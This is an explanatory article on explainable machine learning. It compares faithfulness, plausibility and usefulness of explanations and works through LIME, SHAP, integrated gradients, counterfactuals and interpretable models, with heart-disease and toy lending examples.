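# Can Useful Explanations Be Produced for Modern Machine Learning Models? The Experimental Evidence

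## What an explanation of a model is and what would make it useful

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a trained model gives its outputs. It is needed because nobody chooses the rules that a trained model follows. An algorithm adjusts a set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. In ordinary software, a programmer chooses the rules and can usually point to the line of code behind a surprising result.

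What training leaves behind is a function. It takes an input, does arithmetic on it and returns a score or a probability. The numbers that training has set are the function's parameters. Heart disease supplies a small example. Janosi, Steinbrunn and colleagues (1989), in *Heart Disease*, published the records of patients whom doctors at four centres had examined for coronary artery disease. The best-known part covers 303 patients in Cleveland, with 13 measurements for each. A 1986 study of the Cleveland patients fitted a function with only three inputs, and Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, recovered the same parameters from the public file:

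log-odds of disease = −2.29 + 0.07 × age − 0.85 × sex − 1.10 × pain

Pain runs from 1 (typical angina, the chest pain that comes with exertion and stops with rest) to 4 (no chest pain). Each step away from typical angina divides the odds of disease by about three, and each year of age raises them by about 7%. The function has four parameters, so anyone who can read the formula can see how it works.

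This stops being true as the function grows, partly because there are too many calculations to follow. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposed a strict test of transparency, which a model passes if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Modern language models have hundreds of billions of parameters (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*). At one multiplication a second, a hundred billion multiplications would take about three thousand years. Other kinds of model can fail this test too. Lipton pointed out that a linear formula with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact network.

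A parameter is also hard to interpret apart from the rest of the model. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Publishing all the parameters of a large network would therefore give a complete account of the calculation but would not help a doctor understand why it flagged a particular patient.

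### Kinds of explanation

An intrinsic explanation is the model's own readable structure, such as the four numbers above. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) also presents a model meant to be readable, using data on 1,199 people who went to a general practitioner with chest pain. Each person is described by ten yes/no attributes, such as whether the pain depends on exercise.

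A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training. It is often a feature attribution, a list of numbers measuring how much each part of the input contributed to one output. SHAP, which recurs throughout this literature, produces feature attributions. Other procedures look for a counterfactual, an input that differs from the original in a few respects and gets a different prediction. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) combines the two ideas on the Cleveland data. It starts from a patient without disease, with a cholesterol level of 240 and a peak heart rate of 171, moves to one with disease, with values of 258 and 157, and divides the change in the model's output among the measurements that changed.

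Explanations can also be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that the choice depends on the explanation's purpose: someone whose loan application was rejected needs the reasons for that decision, while a scientist or anyone looking for bias needs the general pattern.

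### Plausible, faithful, useful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. Most of the later argument depends on this distinction. They wrote that researchers often confused the two or didn't say which one they were testing, and they thought the confusion was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stated explicitly that an explanation can be convincing whether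 or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

The heart disease data show that these properties don't always occur together. Pattabhi fitted a larger classifier to the Cleveland patients, using all 13 measurements in the same kind of weighted sum. Given one patient with the disease and one without, it ranks the sick patient higher about 91% of the time.

Suppose the model flags a 60-year-old man, and a language model with access to his full chart writes that the prediction reflects his long history of smoking. This explanation is plausible, and most doctors would accept it without checking. But it is unfaithful, because smoking is not one of the 13 inputs to the prediction and so cannot have entered the calculation.

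Suppose instead that the software reports that the weighted sum of his measurements came out above zero. That is accurate, but it is true of every patient the classifier flags, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. More complex models have the same problem. The classifier in *Aumann-SHAP* adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and ranks patients about as well as this one. A printout of every branch would be perfectly faithful but no help to a clinician at the bedside. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the general point that an explanation may track the model's decision process and still be too technical or too remote from the user's task to act on.

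To be useful as well as faithful, an explanation needs a named task, such as checking the data for errors. The classifier gives chest-pain code 4 a weight of +0.48 and code 1 a weight of −0.25. The dataset's documentation defines code 4 as "asymptomatic" and code 1 as "typical angina". Under those definitions, the weights mean that patients without chest pain are the most likely to have heart disease, which is the reverse of what cardiologists know. An auditor who sees the weights therefore has good reason to suspect a fault. Pattabhi showed that the codes are in fact stored in reverse of their documentation. At the three other sites, 93–96% of the patients with code 4 have all three classical features of angina. The classifier's accuracy could not have revealed this error, because swapping the codes' labels doesn't change its predictions.

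The same sort of evidence has misled many researchers, though. Pattabhi sampled papers that apply SHAP to these data and could read 124 of them. In 32, the researchers said whether a named type of chest pain raises or lowers the risk, and in 25 of those they got the direction wrong. The faulty documentation accounts for 22 of the 25 errors, and in nine of those 22 papers the researchers also gave a medical reason, for instance that severe heart conditions often cause few symptoms. Nobody in the 124 papers spotted the reversal. The SHAP values may well have been faithful to the models, but the researchers' interpretations of them were false, and a plausible medical explanation sometimes hid the error.

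So a claim that an explanation is useful should say for what and to whom. Experimenters measure usefulness as the improvement in a task when people have the explanation, compared with the same help without it. For a doctor, the comparison is usually with AI-only support, where she sees only the prediction. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, insist on this kind of comparison even for engineers repairing a model, since a model that improves after someone has studied the explanations might have improved just as much without them. The chest-pain weights are only a promising case by that standard, because nobody has yet tested whether auditors who have them find the error more often than auditors who don't.

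Simulatability, which lies between faithfulness and usefulness, is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. (Lipton used the word for whether a person can step through the model's calculations, which is a property of the model alone.) Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, treated success at such predictions as a sign that a person understands why the model produces its outputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a similar practical need, that of a doctor who wants to know how a change in a patient's blood pressure would change the prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and uses prediction on related inputs to test faithfulness itself. This is reasonable as a one-way test, because an explanation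 that improves people's predictions must carry some information about the model, but one that doesn't may still be faithful but hard to use.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether modern models can be explained may be asking whether anyone can produce an explanation, whether the explanation is faithful to the model, or whether it helps someone do something.

Explanations are usually easy to produce. SHAP returns a number for every input of almost any classifier, and a language model will nearly always give a reason when asked. But the smoking story shows that such an explanation may be unfaithful, and the weighted sum shows that even a faithful one may not be useful. Günther and colleagues describe a subtler failure of the same kind. A bank tells an applicant that she would get the loan if her account balance rose from $4,000 to $14,000. This may be true of the bank's model,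 but she will naturally assume that a larger balance would also qualify her, and that $14,000 will still be enough when she is two years older. If the model is complicated enough, both assumptions can be wrong, and she can't tell from the explanation.

A trial in which explanations help people does not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg constructed an artificial example in which a system highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers explained by highlighted punctuation and make better decisions as a result, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached any answer.

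*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments on models whose training data contained a deliberate shortcut, a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer. Some training methods made the models' explanations more plausible without making them reliably more faithful, and a model could become more robust against the shortcut while its explanations became less faithful.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an explanation looks wrong, the viewer cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. The fault can also lie in the description of the data, as it did in the chest-pain reversal, where neither the model nor the numbers were wrong.

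Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that an explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so a determined critic will always find inputs where the two diverge. They thought researchers would probably never find a strictly faithful explanation, and asked them to establish instead how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. That question is easier to answer, but it needs an agreed measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three established measures and show that any two of them will rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders.

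### How researchers came to test explanations

For some years, researchers wrote little about how to test explanations. In 2016, Lipton complained that papers called their models interpretable without defining the word. A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim described the prevailing standard as "you'll know it when you see it" and set out three levels of evaluation to replace it.

At the most demanding level, real users do the real task. For the heart disease classifier, cardiologists would diagnose patients with and without the explanations, and the researcher would count their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also used how well human-written explanations help with the same task as a baseline, which few people mention now.

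The middle level still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the classifier's output for a given patient, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Hase and Bansal noticed that some explanations reveal the output that participants are supposed to predict, so they tested people on different cases from the ones explained and first measured how well they predicted without explanations.

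The level that needs the fewest resources involves no people. The researcher picks a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs a model uses, and computes it. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the stand-in tracks something people need. They wanted each level to inform the others.

The scheme is still in use, but work has concentrated on its least expensive kind of evaluation, which uses no human participants. Dembinsky and colleagues, who describe the scheme as one of the most common ways to classify evaluations, found 362 publications that introduce or use measures of this kind, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. At the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues report, one speaker had counted nearly 250 proposed properties of a good explanation across 160 publications, and Stumpf remarked that many studies never involve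 people. Jacovi and Goldberg gave a good reason for leaving people out of some tests. They held that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. But a test without people cannot show that an explanation helps anyone.

### Five positions

Researchers disagree about which kind of explanation, if any, can meet these demands for modern models.

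- Some hold that a separate procedure can explain any trained model from the outside, by studying how its outputs depend on its inputs.
- Others would build models that people can read directly, so that the explanation and the model are the same thing.
- A third camp looks inside trained networks for internal features that correspond to human concepts, and explains the output in terms of those.
- With language models, some researchers ask the model itself to say why it gave an answer, or read the reasoning it writes beforehand.
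- Sceptics maintain that once a model is complex enough, no explanation short enough for a person to use can also be faithful enough to rely on.

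## The case for explaining any trained model from the outside

Supporters of post-hoc explanation want to use the most accurate model available and explain its predictions afterwards. On large datasets, that model is often a deep network or a combination of many decision trees, which even experts struggle to interpret. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, agreed that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For a complex model, they proposed a simpler model that approximates it, so that an explanation doesn't require giving up accuracy.

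Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also argued that a method that only sends inputs to a model and records its outputs is flexible. It will work on kinds of model that nobody has invented yet, and it lets a developer compare very different models in the same terms. They accepted that a simplified explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, so they asked only that it be faithful near one input, where even a complicated function may behave simply.

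Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) made a legal version of the case in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They argued that someone turned down by a bank wants to understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and can do all three without knowing the model's internal logic. They also doubted that anyone could convey that logic, since networks can have over ten million parameters and human working memory holds about seven items.

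The main methods are easiest to compare on a function small enough to check by hand:

f = 2a + b + 4ab

Suppose f is a lender's score, a is 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 if not, and b is 1 if she has savings and 0 if not. An applicant with neither scores 0, one with only a job scores 2, one with only savings scores 1, and one with both scores 7. Having both adds 4 points beyond the 2 for the job and the 1 for savings, and the methods differ in how they treat these 4 points.

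### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues' method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It first describes the input in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph. Then it switches off random parts, typically thousands of times, and records the model's output for each altered input. Each altered input z gets a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Finally, LIME looks for the linear formula g with the smallest weighted error,

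Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

while allowing g only a limited number of parts. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The lender's function has only four possible inputs. If they all get equal weight, the best linear formula is −1 + 4a + 3b, where 4 is the coefficient for the job and 3 is the coefficient for savings. This formula gives 6 for the applicant with both, although her real score is 7. If σ shrinks until only the nearest inputs matter, the coefficients approach 6 and 5. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, and only the user's choice of σ has changed.

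*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends LIME for a quick look at one prediction but warns about this dependence on settings and says explanations can be unstable for patients who resemble few others in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues knew that some functions have no good linear fit even close to the input, so they proposed measuring the fit on the altered inputs and showing the result to the user.

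### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its formula from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a shared cost among players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is what they share:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all features, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the change in output when feature i is added, averaged over all orderings.

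For the applicant with a job and savings, let "absent" mean 0. The job adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes after the savings, so it gets the average, 4. The savings add 1 point if they come first and 5 if they come after the job, so they get 3. The two shares add up to the full 7 points.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula has three properties they wanted. The attributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more in every context. They also showed that LIME produces Shapley values with particular weights, which make its linear formula exact when all features are present and when all are absent. In the lender's case, the linear formula becomes 4a + 3b, which is correct for an applicant with both features or neither, but 2 points too high for an applicant with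 only one.

The proof doesn't define "absent". Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in some value, called the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with savings but no job, the job gets 6 and the savings get 0, because the baseline differs from the applicant being explained only in the job. If the software averages over all four possible applicants as baselines, the job gets 2.5 and the savings get 2.

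*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the uniqueness result meaningless in practice because these choices matter so much. One version of the Shapley value fills in absent features with values that usually accompany the features present. When Sundararajan and Najmi applied it to a linear model of diabetes that used only three of ten measurements, it gave credit to the seven that the model ignored. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature would draw the wrong conclusion. The version that Sundararajan and Najmi prefer, which uses a single fixed baseline, gave those seven features zero credit.

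### Gradients and integrated gradients

For neural networks, a method based on the gradient takes less computation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly, and one backward pass, the calculation already used in training, computes it for all inputs. This method needs access to the network itself, not just its outputs.

If a and b could vary continuously, the gradient at (1,1) would be 6 for the job and 5 for the savings. In this function, removing either input alone lowers the score by the same amount as its gradient. The score falls from 7 to 1 without the job and from 7 to 2 without the savings. The two effects add up to 11, more than the whole score, because each removal takes away the same 4 shared points.

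Gradients can miss an important input altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 and not 1 if the input were 0. Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

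IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As with SHAP, the attributions add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. For an image, the baseline might be a black picture. For the lender's function with baseline (0,0), the job gets the average of 2 + 4α, which is 4, and the savings get the average of 1 + 4α, which is 3.

These are the same as the SHAP values, but integrated gradients and SHAP don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley formula splits it equally. They thought preferring either answer was "somewhat subjective". Other researchers later found counterexamples to the group's claims that only integrated gradients have certain properties. However, in *Four Axiomatic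 Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved uniqueness from four other sets of assumptions.

Attributions to single pixels in an image are often noisy. Grad-CAM instead applies the gradient to the last convolutional layer, where the network represents regions of the image, and produces a coarse heat map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews this method among others.

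### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues proposed giving people counterfactuals, such as the income at which a refused applicant would have got the loan. To find one, a program searches for an input x′ that makes this quantity small:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from the real input x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

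The choice of distance matters greatly. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a simple squared distance, one student's proposed earlier grade average was −1.6. They got sensible answers when they instead divided each change by the feature's typical spread and added up the results, which favours changing only a few features.

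A counterfactual also depends on the decision rule. If the lender accepts any score of at least 1.5, the applicant with a job and savings would lose the loan without her job but keep it without her savings. If the lender requires at least 3, she would lose the loan if she lacked either one.

### Evidence in favour

Some of these methods provably recover the right answer for simple models. Lundberg and Lee showed that in a linear model whose features vary independently, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average. In the three-input heart disease formula, a patient ten years older than average would get 0.07 × 10 = 0.7 for age. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs by other researchers that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear function and that SHAP recovers the parts of a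 generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The paper also proves that such results do not extend to complex functions without further assumptions.

The lender's function shows why additive models are easier to explain. Without the 4ab term, the job is worth 2 and the savings 1 under LIME at any width, SHAP and integrated gradients from (0,0), the gradient, and removal. These methods give different answers for the full function only because the job and the savings interact.

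Attributions have also exposed faults in research models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages it had not seen. LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test messages had the same quirk, so nobody could have detected the fault from the classifier's accuracy. When the headers were removed, it used the names of frequent posters instead.

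The law school network is a second case. In Wachter and colleagues' five examples, the counterfactuals changed only the exam score for the three white students but changed both race and exam score for the two black students. The network's predictions therefore depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warned, though, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

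Both were small research models, and in both cases a person could see at once that the feature was suspicious. LIME's number for "Posting" did not have to be exact for someone to notice the problem. Attributions need much less precision to reveal a suspicious feature than to rank several reasonable ones.

Many practitioners find the methods worth using. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts who had used explanations in language projects. All 15 had used some method that alters the input and observes the output. Eight mentioned SHAP-based methods and seven mentioned LIME. SHAP is also popular in research, as the many papers on the heart disease data show. But popularity is weak evidence of quality, because only four of the 15 experts said their methods met their goals.

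### Cost, and what changes for transformers

Of these attributions, the gradient takes the least computation, requiring only one backward pass. Integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. LIME runs the model once for every altered input. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME with 5,000 altered inputs to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, used 1,000 altered inputs for LIME and 50 steps for integrated gradients.

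Exact Shapley values take far more computation, because the number of feature subsets doubles with every feature. The 13 heart disease measurements have 8,192 subsets, and 20 features have over a million. Software therefore usually samples the subsets or exploits the model's structure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a version for decision trees that is practical for large tree models, because its computation grows only with the number of trees, their leaves and the square of their depth.

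Language models make the problem worse because every word can count as a feature. Removing each word of a 1,000-word prompt once takes 1,000 extra runs of the model, and this doesn't measure the effects of combinations of words. Using gradients avoids those extra runs, but a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model has no access to them.

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, compute attention weights, which determine how much the processing of each word draws on every other word. A user could read these weights directly as an explanation, but Sarpong and Commey's survey sets out the objection that quite different weights can lead to nearly the same output. The survey describes two methods as standard for transformers. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention weights with a term that represents a word's information passing straight through, then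 multiplies the results across successive layers. Relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards through every layer, including the parts that are not attention, while keeping the total constant. It covers more of the calculation than attention rollout does, but it still depends on a chosen rule for dividing the score at each step.

### The disagreement problem

A user who runs several of these methods on one prediction may get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists mostly looked at the top five to ten features, so Krishna and colleagues measured what fraction of the top features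 two explanations had in common. Stricter measures also required the features to have the same rank or sign.

They compared six methods: LIME, a SHAP method, integrated gradients and three simpler uses of the gradient. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, the methods' lists of the five most important features had a fair amount in common. This overlap is weak evidence of agreement, because any two sets of five out of seven features must share at least three. The correlation between complete rankings is more informative, and for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods it was negative for some defendants.

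Disagreement was worse for text. For a news article classifier, Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both explanations. The results for images were mixed. LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top patches, while the pixel rankings of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001. Little of this disagreement can come from using too few samples, because Krishna and colleagues used enough that adding more barely changed the explanations.

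They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

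Later researchers found other sources of disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, examines how a single method's attributions change with its settings. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, kept the method fixed and changed the model. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons between models that made the same predictions, the SHAP rankings correlated below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. The rankings agreed much less between a tree model and a linear model than between two tree models.

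SHAP may still be faithful despite this last result, because models that gave the same yes-or-no answers could have different underlying scores. If a lender demands at least 3 points, the formula a + 2.5b accepts and rejects the same applicants as 2a + b + 4ab. SHAP ranks savings first for one formula and the job first for the other, and both rankings are correct. The finding is more troubling for an applicant who takes the explanation as a fact about her own finances, when it partly reflects which model the lender chose.

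### Different answers to different questions

Defenders reply that most of these disagreements are not contradictions. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods use different baselines or alter the input in different ways, a disagreement between them reflects those choices and reveals nothing about the model. The numbers for the applicant with a job and savings illustrate their point, since all of them are correct:

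| Question | Method | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far would the score fall if she lost only this? | Removal | 6 | 5 |
| How should she divide her lead over someone with neither? | SHAP, baseline (0,0) | 4 | 3 |
| How should she divide her lead over someone who has only savings? | SHAP, baseline (0,1) | 6 | 0 |
| How should she divide her lead over the average of all four applicants? | SHAP, averaged baselines | 2.5 | 2 |
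| Which linear formula best fits all four scores? | LIME, equal weights | 4 | 3 |

An applicant who fears losing her job needs the first row, and an auditor comparing her with a particular rejected applicant needs one of the next two. No single true importance for savings could replace the five rows, because the 4 shared points come from the job and the savings together.

This reply explains well why correctly computed attributions differ, but it leaves users with more work. Of the 25 people Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said the methods' numbers were not comparable, yet many still expected the same top features in the same order. Users can't tell from a chart labelled "feature importance" which question it answers, so Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the baseline and other choices behind every attribution, and offer a ten-item checklist.

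Another response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train a model for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy. This might reduce confusion, but *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* points out that methods can agree and still all be wrong.

The defenders' reply also depends on the honesty of whoever produces the explanation. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that people can manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations to hide what a model relies on.

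## The case for building models that can be read directly

An intrinsic explanation cannot be manipulated in that way, because it is part of the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for building models with intrinsic explanations. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, was mainly concerned with decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, where a wrong prediction can do serious harm.

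### Rudin's argument

Her first premise is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the model on every input, people could use it in place of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell whether his case is one of them.

An explanation that matches a model's outputs may still describe a different calculation from the model's. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear formula to its scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a formula that uses race can approximate the scores of a tool that doesn't.

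This premise is strong against explanations meant to copy a model, but weaker against those that answer a narrower question. In the previous section, the lender's score for the applicant with a job and savings falls by exactly 6 points if she loses her job. That is true even though it reveals little about other applicants. Rudin's objection to such explanations is that they leave out too much. She shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, and they show which parts of the photograph the network used but not how it used them.

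The second premise is that readable models are often just as accurate. Rudin called it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable, particularly when the data are structured and have meaningful features, such as a table of ages and blood pressures. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and trying again.

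If both premises hold, a black box in a high-stakes setting adds risk without any benefit. Rudin therefore considered a rule against deploying one where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would only require companies to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. She accepted that readable models take more computation and expert time to build, and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy. But complexity also causes practical problems. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

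### Rules, points and curves

One of Rudin's examples is a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
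4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, the second rule predicts an arrest. Anyone reading the list can see that the prediction would change if she had one offence fewer or were two years older. The loan applicant whose bank told her to raise her balance to $14,000 had no way to work out anything similar about her own application. The list is also easy to criticise, because a judge can see without an expert's help that it predicts an arrest for every 18-year-old man, even one with no prior offences, and can object if she thinks this unfair.

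Rudin reports that the list has similar error rates to COMPAS on the Broward County data. This is limited evidence that simple models can match complex ones, because COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if the company published it. Her better evidence is from other tests, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate at predicting reoffending.

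A rule list is a decision tree with one long branch. Older algorithms grow a tree one question at a time, always taking the question that helps most at that moment, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS instead looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of them at once. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

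A scoring system gives points for each fact and adds them up. In one that Rudin describes, three facts about earlier arrests are worth a point each, being 18 to 24 on release adds a point, and being 40 or over subtracts one. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so this is a weighted sum like the heart disease formula, but with weights that people can add in their heads. Rounding an ordinary formula's weights tends to make it less accurate, so RiskSLIM, the program that produced this system, searches among whole numbers from the start.

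Generalized additive models are more flexible. They replace each weight with a curve:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The curve for age might be flat until 50 and then rise steeply, which a single weight cannot express. A reader can look at each curve separately because no feature's effect on the total depends on the other features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that linear models and scoring systems are special cases of this kind of model, and describes a successful way to learn the curves. At each step, the algorithm fits shallow trees to the remaining errors using only one feature. After many steps, the trees that use age add up to a single curve for age. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) work this way.

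A model that only adds separate curves misses interactions between features. For the lender's function, 2a + b + 4ab, the best additive formula is the one LIME found with equal weights, which is off by one point for every applicant. EBMs can include terms for pairs of features, such as 4ab, which people can read as a small table or heat map. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), such terms make additive models substantially more accurate while keeping them interpretable. But 20 features have 190 pairs, so a model with many pair terms is no longer quick to read. Even fairly simple models are hard to interpret when there are more than two possible answers, according to the same survey. A rising curve for one diagnosis doesn't mean that the diagnosis becomes more likely, since the curves for the others may rise faster.

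### Accuracy on tables

Early comparisons supported Rudin's position. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand, published more than 15 years earlier, in which simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. The two Cleveland heart disease classifiers, one simple and one complex, fit this pattern.

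Newer benchmarks are less kind to readable models. The usual competitors are boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are programs for building them. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess, in which a higher rating means that a method wins more of its contests with other methods. These are the ratings of tuned models that each combine several trained versions:

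| Method | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | 1489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | 1446 | 9.1% |
| TabPFNv2 | 1414 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |

A gap of 240 points implies that LightGBM beats EBM about 80% of the time. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than a combination of several, scored even lower, at 1236. But the last column shows that the typical loss is modest. Very roughly, where an EBM has an error of 10%, LightGBM would have about 9.3%. Some hospitals might accept that difference in exchange for curves their doctors can check.

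Models that can be read directly have since faced stronger competition. TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many tables. It takes the training rows of a new table as part of its input and predicts the remaining rows without further training. *TabTune* (2025) put the typical advantage of such models over boosted trees at 2–4 percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost across 49 classification datasets. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047.

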